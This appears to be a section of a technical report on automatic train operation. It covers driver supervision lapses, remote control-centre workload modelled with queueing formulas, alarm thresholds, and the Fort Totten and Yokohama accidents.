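Even a perfectly attentive driver cannot shorten the braking distance. At an assumed braking rate of 0.9 metres per second squared, a train needs about 1,100 m to stop from 160 km/h and about 270 m from 80 km/h. It travels further still while the driver recognises the danger and reaches for the brake, and while the braking force builds up.

| Speed | Braking distance | Total with a 2-second delay | Total with a 5-second delay |
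|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 69 m | 91 m | 124 m |
| 80 km/h | 274 m | 319 m | 385 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,097 m | 1,186 m | 1,320 m |

Suppose a driver at 80 km/h could first see a person on the track 350 m ahead. In this case, the driver's alertness determines whether the train hits the person, because the train stops about 30 m short after a two-second delay but hits the person at about 29 km/h after a five-second delay.

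A driver travelling at 160 km/h who sees a car on a level crossing 600 m ahead cannot stop the train in time. The train hits the car at about 117 km/h if the driver takes two seconds to brake, and at about 130 km/h after five. The driver can only sound the horn and reduce the force of the collision. The same is true at GoA1, so ATO does not create this limit, but it can add to the delay by making the driver slower to notice or act. A railway that justifies GoA2 by the presence of a driver should therefore work out how far ahead the driver can see on each stretch of line. Where that distance is shorter than the stopping distance, fences and protected crossings improve safety more than a driver watching from the cab.

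### An unauthorised trip in Washington

On 17 March 2023 a Silver Line train carrying passengers ran past the platform at Innovation Center station in Washington while under automatic control. WMSC's *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) includes the investigation. The transit authority had not yet lifted its ban on ATO or certified the platforms for it, but the driver had switched it on anyway, first citing curiosity and later a wish to rest the hands. Although this was therefore not normal GoA2 service, the investigation is a detailed record of someone supervising an automatic train and stepping in too late.

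Before each station, the train should detect trackside markers that trigger a programmed stop. At Innovation Center it failed to detect them and did not slow down. The driver pressed the ATO stop button and then the emergency brake, but the train was already near the end of the platform and overran it by about 114 feet (35 m), or one and a half cars.

The driver had to notice that something had not happened, as did the remote driver in the Dutch trial when ATO was late to brake for a red signal. At a platform, there is very little time to notice this. An eight-car train is about 185 m long, judging by the length of the cars in the overrun. Trains in Washington may now enter a station at up to 42 mph (68 km/h), and at 0.9 metres per second squared they would need 196 m to stop from that speed. A driver who waited until the front of the train reached the platform would already be too late with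 ordinary braking, and each further second of delay would add 19 m.

The driver blamed their slow reactions on not having used ATO for a long time. That explanation is weak, because the driver later admitted using ATO several times that year, and records showed repeated use earlier that morning. ATO had stopped correctly at two stations on the previous trip, including Innovation Center in the other direction, which may have encouraged too much trust. Cab video from that trip showed the driver eating and drinking, mostly while ATO was driving. The driver had also been on the payroll for more than 200 hours in two weeks without a day off, although investigators saw no signs of fatigue. Controllers also missed that the train was in automatic mode, although their display showed it.

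### Authorised service in Washington and London

Washington authorised ATO on the Red Line in December 2024 and on the other lines in May and June 2025. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) records 133 station overruns on the Red Line by late January 2025, 119 of them in automatic mode. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 overruns across the whole network between January and late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when drivers mostly drove by hand. The size of the increase is uncertain because the commission's earlier report counted 155 by the start of October 2024. Even using the higher 2024 figure, overruns more than tripled, although most lines had ATO for only part of the 2025 period.

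Much of this was an equipment problem. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025) describes the Red Line's system as reactivated 1960s technology, and WMSC identified train software as a contributing factor on the 7000-series cars. During a test of revised software in November 2025, one train stopped with an error code until the operator restarted ATO, and it later stopped short at the middle of a platform. The overruns still matter for supervision because a driver was in the cab each time, but judging how well drivers supervise would also require a count of the faulty approaches they corrected.

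Some of the interventions may have made matters worse. Metrorail identified two buttons, ATO Stop and Cancel Station Stop, as potential causes of overruns. It told drivers never to press Cancel Station Stop, and to press ATO Stop only if the train lost its programmed stop or was going faster than 20 mph at a marker labelled 150 feet. If the marker is 150 feet (46 m) from the stopping point, this leaves almost no margin, because a train going at exactly 20 mph and braking at 0.9 metres per second squared needs 44 m to stop. A driver who follows the rule may therefore have to brake harder than usual or may overrun, but intervening earlier may spoil a stop that ATO would have made correctly.

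An incident on London's Jubilee line shows what can happen when a quiet job suddenly becomes busy. In September 2018 a fault opened some of a train's doors at Finchley Road and left the driver unable to control them. While trying to fix the problem, the driver operated a switch that bypassed the circuit preventing departure with open doors. The train then ran to the next station at up to 62 km/h with ten doorways open and about 30 passengers on board, none of whom fell out. RAIB's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019) lists the sudden jump in workload as a probable influence, along with fatigue or low blood sugar. The train also had no audible warning that the circuit was bypassed.

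Two accidents on the Northern line in 2023 happened during routine departures from a platform. At Archway, closing doors caught the coat of a 101-year-old passenger, and the train dragged the passenger about 2 m, breaking their shoulder. At Chalk Farm, a train dragged another passenger about 20 m before their trapped coat came free. The driver there did not notice and continued the journey.

RAIB considers it possible that ATO affected both drivers. Both had spent less time than average at the stations just before, according to *Investigating human factors in PTI events* (Steel, 2024), a RAIB inspector's presentation on accidents between platform and train. That fits the idea that they were working through each stop automatically, but the evidence is indirect and there are other explanations. A countdown in the cab encourages prompt departure, and in RAIB's reconstruction of Chalk Farm, a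 person standing where the passenger had been was hard to see on the monitor. The Archway driver also did not believe that the pilot light could come on with something trapped in the doors, although the doors can close on an object as thin as a coat without detecting it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time on every shift. After a passenger was trapped and dragged at Notting Hill Gate in 2018, RAIB recommended that London Underground consider regular manual driving where feasible. London Underground decided against it because manual driving could significantly disrupt the timetable. Lo and colleagues cite Dutch simulator work that raised the possibility of limiting ATO to set intervals, but it is still unclear which parts of a journey would need the limit.

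The case for regular manual driving is stronger for maintaining skill than for maintaining attention. Practice preserves a driver's feel for the brake, but twenty minutes of it at the start of a shift will not necessarily help the driver notice a trespasser three hours later. None of these proposals includes a trial that measured whether drivers who alternate between the two modes miss fewer hazards. Still, a railway that expects drivers to drive manually in storms has good reason to schedule practice in fine weather. Drivers on lines where ATO is seldom available need practice supervising it, since they can forget how.

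An alertness device such as a vigilance pedal requires a regular response and stops the train if none comes. It can detect that a driver has fallen asleep or collapsed, but not whether the driver is looking at the track. Bainbridge made a similar point about requiring operators to keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic responses in the experiment with 15 drivers also suggest that pressing the pedal promptly is weak evidence of attention.

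In *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of an added task on ten participants, who each completed two undemanding drives in a training simulator. During one drive, an experimenter asked questions related to the driving task at fixed intervals. According to the participants' own ratings, the questions raised arousal and delayed sleepiness. But the researchers found no difference in speed control or in responses to track workers and a failed level crossing. They suggest that motivated drivers may have compensated for boredom, or that the simulator measured reactions too coarsely. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The drives did not use ATO, so the results apply to GoA2 only by analogy.

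A related idea is to give drivers more events to detect. Bainbridge warned that if this were done by making the automation fail more often, operators would stop trusting it.

Britain has mostly relied on advising drivers how to manage underload, the state in which too little mental work impairs performance. RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, developed a toolbox of techniques for this. RSSB's *Human factors case studies* describes a six-week trial at two companies, after which drivers reported that the techniques worked for them. The trial did not measure whether they drove more safely. London Underground's own version includes standing up and changing posture. RAIB criticised this approach for trying to improve individual performance when changes to the overall system are more likely to succeed.

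Simulator training suits the Jubilee line incident better, because the driver there met an unfamiliar fault under time pressure. RAIB recommended that drivers practise technical faults in a simulated cab, as airline pilots have long done. Bainbridge would add that drivers can't rehearse a fault nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general ways of diagnosing problems as well as specific responses. She also expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, because they get the least experience in ordinary work.

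Her other advice was that automatic systems should fail obviously. A train that misses its station markers could sound an alarm while there is still room to brake, and a bypassed door circuit could trigger one before departure. Drivers would then have fewer things to notice unaided. After Chalk Farm, RAIB asked London Underground to evaluate technology that detects thin objects in doors or a person being dragged. London Underground had already concluded that sensitive door edges were the best option for new trains but too expensive to fit to existing ones. On existing trains, the safety of a passenger with a trapped coat still depends largely on the driver checking a small screen.

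## Supervising several trains from a control centre

Much of the staff saving that railways expect from driverless trains depends on supervision by exception, in which a remote supervisor attends to a train only when there is a reason to. This works well as long as few trains need help at once.

### What the screens show and which alarm comes first

DLR has built a prototype control room in which one remote operator is responsible for every train in an area. *Automation in Railway* (Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, 2024) describes a large wall projection that shows the current situation in the area to the operator, the dispatcher and the traffic controllers, who share the room. When a train stops, for example because of a door fault or animals on the track, the operator gets a takeover request and live video from the front of the train. The operator assesses the situation, drives the train clear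 if necessary, and returns it to automatic operation.

Video from one train is useful when the operator has a reason to look at it, but live views from twenty trains would be a poor substitute for twenty drivers. At three seconds per picture, a full round would take a minute, in which a train at 80 km/h covers 1.3 km. Supervision by exception therefore needs sensors or barriers to deal with hazards on the track ahead, while the supervisor deals with trains that have already stopped or reported a problem.

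*Neue Arbeitsplätze im automatisierten Bahnverkehr* (Naumann, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario studied by DLR in which the operator receives several takeover requests in parallel, has to rank them, and passes some on. In another scenario, a train reports a problem while still moving, such as an overheating axle bearing or deteriorating sensor data. In the job design summarised in *Remote train operation (RTO)* (Dressler, Quante and Mühl, 2026), the system proposes an order of priority and the operator decides.

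The order in which a supervisor deals with alarms should depend on what could happen to each train while it waits. If the list contains a door fault at a platform, an overheating bearing on a moving freight train, and smoke in a carriage in a tunnel, the door fault can wait longest, even if it came first. The order should also change with time. A train stopped between stations with passengers on board becomes more urgent every minute, since somebody may eventually force a door. A single power failure can set off an alarm on every train in a section, and if the display lists these alarms separately, the supervisor has to read them all to discover that they have one cause.

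### Many trains to supervise, one to drive

In July 2026, Funke and colleagues proposed a division of work in which a remote supervisor oversees several freight trains and a remote driver drives only one. A train might need remote driving because its sensors no longer perceive the track reliably, or because of an incident on the line.

A supervisor can leave a normally running train alone for an hour because ATO is driving it within the limits of ATP, but a remote driver has to pay continuous attention. On a freight train, the driver has to apply power gradually so that the couplings stretch without a jolt, and reduce it gradually so that the wagons don't run into each other. The air brake also acts with a considerable delay along the train. If a remote driver spent ten seconds on another train's alarm while driving at 20 km/h, the train would travel 56 m with nobody watching the track.

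ATO-Cargo, a German-Dutch freight project, divides the work in the same way, with separate desks for the two roles. According to Naumann, Petersen and colleagues, a supervisor at one desk monitors a fleet in a particular area. When a train has a fault or raises an alarm, the supervisor starts handing it over to an available remote driver at another desk. The remote driver can switch on the train's cameras, run functional tests and take control, while the supervisor continues to monitor the rest of the fleet.

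The project's one-year trial uses a remote workstation at Kijfhoek, a Dutch freight yard, and covers about 50 use cases on the line from Rotterdam to Zevenaar. *Human Factors Contributions Along System Development Phases*, by Brandenburger, Petersen and Quante, specifies a safety driver in the cab in every mode. The trial can therefore show whether the two desks work together, but like the NS trial, it cannot show how many people a finished service would need.

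### How many trains one person can supervise

Plans for remote supervision are vague about the number of trains. Funke and colleagues refer to "multiple trains", and Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich refer to all the trains in an area without saying how many that is. *Tele-Tf* (the German abbreviation for a remote train driver) by Quante, Dreßler and colleagues (2026) lists the size of the area among the things researchers still need to test at a simulated workplace.

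Even a reliable figure from a metro or a mining railway would have to be interpreted carefully, because trains per desk and trains per employee are different ratios. A desk that operates 20 hours a day needs 140 hours of cover a week. If each employee spends 32 hours a week at the desk, after allowing for leave and training, the railway needs between four and five people to staff it. Thirty trains per desk is then about seven trains per employee.

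A figure from one railway also doesn't transfer to another whose trains need help more often. The load on a supervisor depends on three quantities:

U = N × λ × T

N is the number of trains, λ is the number of calls per train-hour, and T is the average length of a call in hours. A call is anything that needs the supervisor's attention, whether or not anybody speaks. U is the share of one person's time that calls take up.

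Suppose a railway has 30 trains, each of which needs help once every 20 hours, for 8 minutes on average. The supervisor gets 1.5 calls an hour and spends 12 minutes of each hour on them, so U is 20%. If calls arrive at random and independently, a new call is equally likely to come at any moment, so the chance that the supervisor is busy when it comes equals U. About one call in five must therefore wait.

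The length of the wait depends on how much call lengths vary. If every call took exactly 8 minutes, a delayed train would wait 5 minutes on average. If calls still averaged 8 minutes but most were short and a few very long, the average wait could easily be 10 minutes, because a train that has to wait is more likely to be stuck behind a long call. The table uses a standard queueing model with variable call lengths, averaging 8 minutes, and increases the number of trains assigned to one supervisor.

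| Trains | Share of time on calls (U) | Calls that must wait | Average wait for a delayed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 1 in 5 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 40% | 2 in 5 | 13 minutes |
| 90 | 60% | 3 in 5 | 20 minutes |
| 120 | 80% | 4 in 5 | 40 minutes |

At 120 trains, four in five passenger calls would have to wait, for an average of 40 minutes, even though the supervisor still has 12 free minutes an hour. Control room staff, like firefighters, need to be idle for much of the time if they are to respond quickly.

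U also does not reflect the effect of long calls. In the earlier case, twenty trains that each need half an hour of help every 50 hours also produce a load of 20%, and one call in five must again wait. But in the same model, the average delayed train now waits about 38 minutes.

Far fewer calls have to wait when supervisors share trains. If two people share 60 trains and either can answer any call, only about one call in 15 must wait, for 5 minutes on average. If each answers only for their own 30 trains, the figure returns to one in five. This supports having several remote operators share an area, with any of them able to take any train, as drivers and traffic controllers chose in a workshop for Quante and colleagues' project.

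Participants in the same workshop preferred one person to do both the supervising and the remote driving. This avoids a handover and makes the work more varied, but it requires colleagues who can cover the other trains. Suppose one call in three on the invented railway needs half an hour of remote driving after the supervisor's 8 minutes. With separate jobs, the supervisor is still busy 20% of the time and the remote driver 25%. One person doing both would be busy 45% of the time, and could not leave a moving train to answer the next alarm.

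### When many trains need help at once

The one-in-five figure holds only if trains need help independently of each other, and in a storm they don't. Suppose fallen branches stop ten of the thirty trains within ten minutes. If calls were independent, the chance of this would be about one in five trillion. The supervisor now has 80 minutes of work, and the last train waits more than an hour. With 18 hours of service a day, the supervisor already spends about 108 hours a month on calls, so the extra 80 minutes would barely change a monthly average.

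Bad weather can also make each call longer, for example if somebody has to walk to the train. If the call rate triples and the average length doubles, U rises from 20% to 120%, and the queue grows until the weather improves.

A radio failure is worse in one respect, because it also takes away the supervisor's means of helping. Funke and colleagues want a remotely driven train to brake automatically in an emergency if it loses its data link while moving, since the remote driver could no longer stop it. If a railway applied this rule to all its driverless trains, one failed radio mast could stop every train in range, and the supervisor would have no pictures or voice link from any of them.

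A supervisor can also receive several emergency alerts at once. Funke and colleagues describe how a Dutch dispatcher sends alerts to trains according to their position. A supervisor with six driverless trains near an incident would presumably have to account for all six.

The average load is therefore a poor basis for staffing a control room. A better basis is how many trains a plausible storm or equipment failure could stop at once, how long each could safely stand, and who could join the supervisor within that time. The railway can also prevent some calls by holding trains at platforms early. A train held at a platform with its doors open needs much less attention than one stopped between stations, so this may help more than adding a second desk.

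More reliable trains make a supervisor's ordinary days easier but provide less practice in handling serious problems. In the example, the supervisor handles 12 calls in an eight-hour shift. If the trains became ten times as reliable, this would fall to about one. Suppose one call in fifty concerns smoke. A supervisor who works 200 shifts a year would then deal with smoke about five times a year instead of 48. Simulator training is a better way to replace the lost practice than giving each supervisor 300 trains, because a storm that stopped a third of them would leave one person with 100 stopped trains.

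### How ATO increased controllers' workload in a Dutch simulation

In the Dutch simulation where GoA2 added to controllers' workload (Dressler and colleagues, March 2026), a driver was in the cab, so it did not test remote supervision. It was, however, the first Dutch simulation in which traffic control staff worked with ATO information in their own traffic management system.

The study took place at the Utrecht facilities of ProRail, the Dutch infrastructure manager, and covered the busy line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, through Schiphol Airport. Each full team had a train driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller, who reroutes, replans and cancels trains over a wider area. Seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers took part over seven days, and a simulation expert filled in for absent controllers.

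Every team worked through two scenarios, once with today's trains and once with ATO on all trains. In the delay scenario, several trains ran 6 to 10 minutes late and delayed others. In the disruption scenario, after ten quiet minutes, police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

| Scenario | Role | Average workload without ATO | Average workload with ATO |
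|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delays | Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption | Traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

For the controllers, the increase was statistically significant overall and in the delay scenario, but not in the disruption scenario. Average trust in automation across all participants fell from 3.5 out of 5 before the first session to 3.2 after the last, a small but significant drop. Drivers' trust hardly changed and the network controllers' average fell from 3.7 to 3.1, but the differences between roles were not significant.

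The extra work came from a mismatch between ATO and the way Dutch controllers handle delays. At present, when a train runs late, a traffic controller changes the time at which the system will set its route but leaves the timetable as it is. An ATO train drives to the timetable, so someone has to change it. In the simulation, network controllers did this by reworking the paths of late trains in the traffic management system, which did not detect conflicts between trains or suggest solutions. Dutch controllers also plan in whole minutes, while ATO drives to the second.

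The controllers judged this version unacceptable for real operation. Dressler and colleagues see two options: adapt the traffic management system to Dutch roles, or redistribute work between the roles to suit the European system. Either could remove much of the increase, so it is not inherent in ATO. Late trains generated calls even though nothing was wrong with them, which raised λ in the load formula. Better software or procedures could lower λ again.

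The experiment may have overstated or understated the increase in workload. Controllers, like the drivers, found the ATO sessions easier because they had already met the scenarios, which should have lowered their workload ratings, but the ratings rose. On the other hand, they had only a short training session on the new functions, and software bugs interrupted some runs. None of the network controllers and only five of the 13 traffic controllers knew the area. Because of the technical problems, the researchers did not analyse performance, so the study does not show whether controllers made more mistakes as well as feeling busier.

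### Other work between calls

The supervisor in the invented example is free for 80% of the shift. Filling that time with watching displays would be permanent monitoring, which Naumann, Brandenburger and Jipp (2017) argued against because it causes the same fatigue and loss of awareness as watching from a cab. They favoured an operator who intervenes for a limited time and is not permanently responsible for trains that somebody else or the automation is driving.

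*Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, by Naumann and Dreßler, describes DLR's later proposal for an on-call workplace, where operators do other meaningful railway work and an alarm alerts them when a train needs attention. This is meant to prevent the monotony of watching a system that rarely fails, which can harm performance, skills, job satisfaction and health. The results of DLR's fatigue experiment favoured control-centre work over GoA2 driving, but the remote staff in that experiment did get calls for help.

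Six drivers and four traffic controllers helped to define the job of supervising several trains from a control centre. They considered 25 features of the work and chose their preferred version of each. In the resulting design, operators look at a train only when the system prompts them to, control one train at a time, and finish with it before taking another. Quante and colleagues then described a working day in this job to 64 drivers and 34 traffic controllers in an online survey. About a third said they would very probably retrain for it.

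Of the other work, the respondents liked helping colleagues, training other staff, continuing their own training and driving trains remotely in normal service. Remote driving would also maintain the skill needed in an emergency. They least wanted to answer customers' questions. Both groups gave low ratings to the job's unpredictability and to interruptions of their other work, and drivers disliked sitting at a desk. Quante and colleagues suggest reserving fixed times for other work and letting drivers spend part of their working time in a cab. A colleague would have to cover the trains during the reserved times, which would reduce the saving.

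The call rate determines how disruptive the interruptions are. At 1.5 random calls an hour, the supervisor has a 22% chance of a full hour without one. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 86%. The on-call workplace therefore suits railways whose trains rarely need help, which is also where passive watching would be most monotonous. On a busier railway, the calls provide variety, and other work has to be simple enough to interrupt at any moment.

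The survey measured how attractive people found the job, so it can't show how quickly or how well they would respond to an alarm after an hour of other work. It also doesn't establish how many trains each operator should supervise. As with any system where operators help only on request, nobody would be watching for a fault that raises no alarm.

### What research on remote rail work lacks

Nick, Kluy and Deml (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) screened 505 publications from five databases for their review, *Teleoperation in Rail and Tram Systems*, and analysed 20 on the remote operation of trains and trams. They found few validated measures of performance, few studies that compared one design with another, and little consistent theory. Seven of the 20 were conceptual papers, reviews or frameworks. Railways therefore have little evidence on whether one desk works better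 than two, or whether supervising 20 trains is safer than supervising 40.

None of the 20 publications dealt with remote assistance, in which a person helps with a decision but does not drive the train. This is a serious gap, because supervisors by exception often give this kind of help when they judge whether a fault can wait or a stopped train may continue. Research has concentrated on remote driving (nine publications) and supervision (eight). Only one of the 20 was about metros, although metros have run without onboard staff since the 1980s and their operators must have more experience of remote supervision than anyone else.

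There may be more evidence than the review suggests. Nick and colleagues excluded 38 other publications on control rooms from this analysis, and some of them may cover alarms and workload. Operators' own records would not normally appear in a research database either. If a few metros published how often their trains need help, how long each intervention takes and how many people are on duty, other railways could estimate their own staffing from real values of λ and T. The records would need to include the worst days, because a supervisor's workload on an average day is a poor guide to the workload during a storm.

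## How the automation recognises conditions it cannot handle

An on-call operator can safely do other work only if trains reliably call for help. In the European Union Agency for Railways paper, Niels Brandenburger proposes help on request, in which the automation must call remote staff when it exceeds a tolerable margin of error.

Some of the situations he considers hard to automate are easier for a train to detect than others. Onboard equipment can usually detect when train protection is unavailable or the train's position is uncertain. It has no instrument for detecting a platform full of excited sports fans, though it may register a problem if one of them forces a door. The proposal therefore seems strongest for failures inside the control system, although accidents in Washington and Yokohama showed that these can also go undetected.

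### From sensor to takeover request

Sensors measure the state of the track and the train, and self-diagnosis checks that the sensors and computers are working. The automation then compares the results with its operational design domain. If conditions fall outside it, the automation brings the train to a safe state and sends a person a takeover request. A failure at an early step prevents the later ones, including the takeover request.

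*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a GoA4 train that NS ran in the summer of 2025, with a safety driver on board, on the line it had used for its remotely watched train. A stereo camera took ten pictures a second, and an image-recognition model searched them for people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops. The train stopped for anything on the track or within 0.5 m of it, and slowed for anything up to 1.5 m away.

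Before and during each movement, a computer checked that it was connected to the perception and positioning systems, that the train had a valid reference point on the track, and that nobody had taken manual control. If the perception system went a tenth of a second without new data, it reported a failure. The train then braked and could not move automatically until the fault cleared.

These checks show whether the equipment is working, but not whether conditions suit it. None of them covers darkness, fog or a speed too high for the camera's range. A camera sending pictures of thick fog would apparently pass if the pictures arrived on time. In the trial, people judged whether conditions were suitable, and runs took place only in daylight and mostly in good weather.

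The British principles for unattended trains also require a train that has stopped between stations to remain stationary until its onboard system confirms that it is safe to move. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the train counts as failed and recovery begins. This safeguard works even when the faulty equipment cannot report its own failure.

### What stops the train and what only alerts a controller

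The Office of Rail and Road requires the train to stop automatically for some problems, while others only have to be reported to a controller.

| Trigger | Automatic response | The controller's part |
|---|---|---|
| Derailment | Train brakes to a stop | Receives an alert and may have to stop other trains |
| Obstacle on the track ahead | Train brakes to a stop | An authorised person decides whether it may continue |
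| Obstacle beside a train leaving a platform | Emergency braking; the next train may not enter | Receives an alarm |
| Unauthorised door opening | Emergency stop; power supply disconnected | Receives an alert and may have to stop other trains |
| Passenger alarm, any part of the train still in a platform | Train stops or stays where it is | Sees the camera picture and resets the alarm |
| Passenger alarm between stations | No automatic stop | Directs the train to the next suitable stopping point |
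| Fire alarm on the train | No automatic stop required | Receives an alarm and the camera picture |
| Slippery rails | No automatic stop required | Receives an alert and follows a prepared plan |
| Safety-critical train fault | No automatic stop required | Chooses between an immediate stop and later withdrawal |
| Doors that will not close | Train cannot start | Receives an alarm after a set number of attempts |

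A failure of the emergency voice link in any carriage counts as a safety-critical fault, so the train has to monitor these links.

The principles do not explain the division, but it probably depends on whether stopping at once makes people safer. A derailed train does more damage with every metre it travels. If there is a fire on board, running to the next station may be safer than stopping in a tunnel, where evacuation is slow. This would also explain why a passenger alarm stops a train that is leaving a platform but not one between stations.

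When an event only raises an alert, the response depends heavily on a controller being free. If the controller is busy with another call, a train that has braked for an obstacle stays stopped, but a train with a fire alarm keeps moving, covering a kilometre every minute at 60 km/h. A railway could reduce the danger with a default response, such as holding the train at the next station if nobody answers, though the principles do not require one.

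### False alarms and missed conditions

A detector can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, or fail to raise one when something is. Two rates measure these errors:

False alarm rate = alarms without a hazard ÷ all situations without a hazard

Miss rate = hazards without an alarm ÷ all hazards

A false alarm delays passengers, and repeated false alarms make staff less likely to believe the next one. If the automation misses a condition it cannot handle, the train carries on and nobody receives a request to intervene.

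Many detectors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose a metro makes a million runs between stations each year, and a dangerous object is on the track in 100 of them. Suppose also that the scores for clear and obstructed runs form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres five standard deviations apart. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold, which is measured in standard deviations above the average score for a clear run.

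| Threshold | False alarm rate | False stops a year | Miss rate | Obstacles missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 6,200 | 0.62% | Less than 1 |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 1,350 | 2.3% | 2 |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 230 | 6.7% | 7 |
| 4.0 | 0.003% | 30 | 16% | 16 |

Each step removes most of the false stops but misses more obstacles. Because real obstacles are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is very low. At a threshold of 3.0, about 93% of stops are false. A supervisor who has found nothing after a dozen stops may look less carefully at the pictures from the next one, so false alarms can cause people to miss hazards that the equipment detected.

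Better sensors can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. A railway can also make false alarms less disruptive. The Dutch GoA4 train slowed down rather than stopping for a person beside the track, so a false alarm delayed it by only seconds, and the railway could use a more sensitive setting.

Braakman and colleagues explain that the signal-reading camera system on NS's remotely watched train never showed the remote driver readings below a confidence threshold, often 70%. To avoid annoying the driver, it also suppressed most repeats of readings the driver had already dealt with. This is reasonable when the driver is watching the line anyway. It would be backwards for a driver who waits for requests, because the least certain readings would never produce one.

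### The train that the track circuit lost at Fort Totten

Washington's Metro detects trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an audio-frequency signal through the rails of one section of track to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles divert the signal, and a relay drops to show that the section is occupied. A failed transmitter has the same effect, so an ordinary fault stops trains unnecessarily. Engineers call this design fail-safe because it tolerates false alarms to avoid missing a train.

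Before the Fort Totten collision of 22 June 2009, a track circuit failed to detect a train. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter from the US accident investigators to the transit authority, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter spread through the equipment racks to the receiver, which registered it as the proper signal. The circuit therefore indicated that the track was clear while a train was on it. That train stopped because the control system no longer sent it speed commands. The system kept sending speed commands to the train behind until it hit the stopped train at 44 mph (71 km/h) or more. Nine people died, including the driver of the second train.

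The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days. Earlier trains evidently had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where another circuit detected them. The control system sent no takeover request because it could not distinguish the false signal from a true one and so had registered no fault.

Comparing the circuit's readings with other data could have exposed the problem, since a train cannot vanish between two sections. After two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station in 2005, the authority developed a tool that searched control-centre records for track circuits that had stopped detecting trains. It also devised a better maintenance test, which simulated a train in the middle of the section as well as at the end. But the authority stopped using the tool, and none of the six signalling staff whom investigators interviewed knew the 2005 bulletin that introduced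 the test. The NTSB concluded that the test would have identified the faulty circuit. A 1980 analysis of possible collisions, done for the authority, had not considered track circuit failures.

The control centre was also receiving too many alarms. Tyson (2010) reported in the *Washington Post* that track circuit problems set off thousands each week. Even 2,000 a week would be one every five minutes, day and night, so an alarm about another circuit might not have led anybody to stop the trains.

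Tests after the collision found the same kind of oscillation in the transmitters of 208 track circuits. Only eight exceeded the limit at which the authority required correction. The investigators considered the remaining risk unacceptable and recommended removing every module of that type.

### The train that ran backwards in Yokohama

On 1 June 2019 a driverless train carrying 25 passengers set off in the wrong direction from the Shin-Sugita terminus on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line. It hit the buffer stop at 25 km/h, injuring 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a broken cable.

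The cable carried the outbound direction command to the motors. Vibration had rubbed its insulation away against a steel edge, and it failed during an outbound trip within the previous hour. The train completed that trip because the motor controller stored the last direction it had received. A separate cable carried the inbound command, so the return to Shin-Sugita was also normal. When the train was due to go outbound again, no new command reached the controller, so it drove the motors in the stored inbound direction, towards the end of the track.

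Several safeguards should have prevented this. Station equipment required the train to confirm its direction, but the confirmation came from the circuit that selected the leading cab, which was correctly set to outbound. The broken cable that caused the wrong movement had also disabled the detector for reverse running, which needed a live direction signal to compare with the rotation of the wheels.

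The line also had overrun protection at the terminus, but it relied on an antenna in the car that should have been leading. Because the train was running backwards, the antenna was at the rear and reached the protected section only after the collision. The train hit the buffer stop about eight seconds after it started moving. The dispatchers had received no warning before departure, and a passenger told them over the intercom that the train had run the wrong way.

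The Japan Transport Safety Board examined six other Japanese operators of unattended trains. Their equipment compares several sources of direction information and does not let the train move if the sources disagree. The Yokohama company's older trains would not have moved either, because their controllers had no memory for direction. The board points out that a crew can be expected to notice a train running backwards and stop it, so an unattended railway needs equipment that does the same.

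A self-check should therefore measure what the train is doing, through a circuit that would not be affected by the fault being checked for. Missing information should also count as a fault. The train's event recorder had registered the loss of the outbound signal while the train was running. If that had raised an alarm, the company would have had most of an hour to withdraw the train.

### What the Dutch GoA4 trial achieved

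NS's GoA4 train completed 49 automatic runs between June and September 2025, covering about 392 km in 9 hours 45 minutes. The safety driver could stop it or take over at any time, and a second qualified person on board could also stop the test. In the early days the safety driver intervened when the train lost its position, failed to restart after an intermediate stop, conflicted with other trains' timetables or approached an obstacle incorrectly. Once engineers had fixed the early faults, obstacle detection needed no further interventions. Braakman and colleagues do not give the total number of interventions, so the trial's intervention rate cannot be compared with those of other railways.

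In static tests the stereo camera consistently detected a person at 50 m and a train or buffer stop at 70 m. A second set of sensors, including a longer-range camera and a laser scanner, detected them from 20 m farther away, but the team did not use it while the train was moving. If the equipment takes one second to react, the train can stop within 50 m from 34 km/h. To keep the intended 15 m gap as well, it could travel at no more than about 28 km/h.

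The train went considerably faster for much of the route. The trial report gives the maximum test speed as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in others. At 80 km/h the train needs 247 m to stop, so if it first detected a person 50 m ahead, it would hit them at about 75 km/h. On the open line, which has three level crossings between Hengelo and Enschede, protection against obstacles therefore depended mainly on the safety driver. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a 30 km/h limit outside the yards and stations, which would slow the service, and adding trackside sensors at level crossings and curves.

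The moving tests with a mannequin took place at 20 km/h on a yard track, in dry daylight. The system missed no obstacles, but there may have been as few as ten runs. With ten successes in ten runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests without a miss, in conditions representative of the real line. The mannequin was adult-sized and wore a reflective vest. This suits a test of detecting yard workers, but a child or a trespasser in dark clothes would be harder to see.

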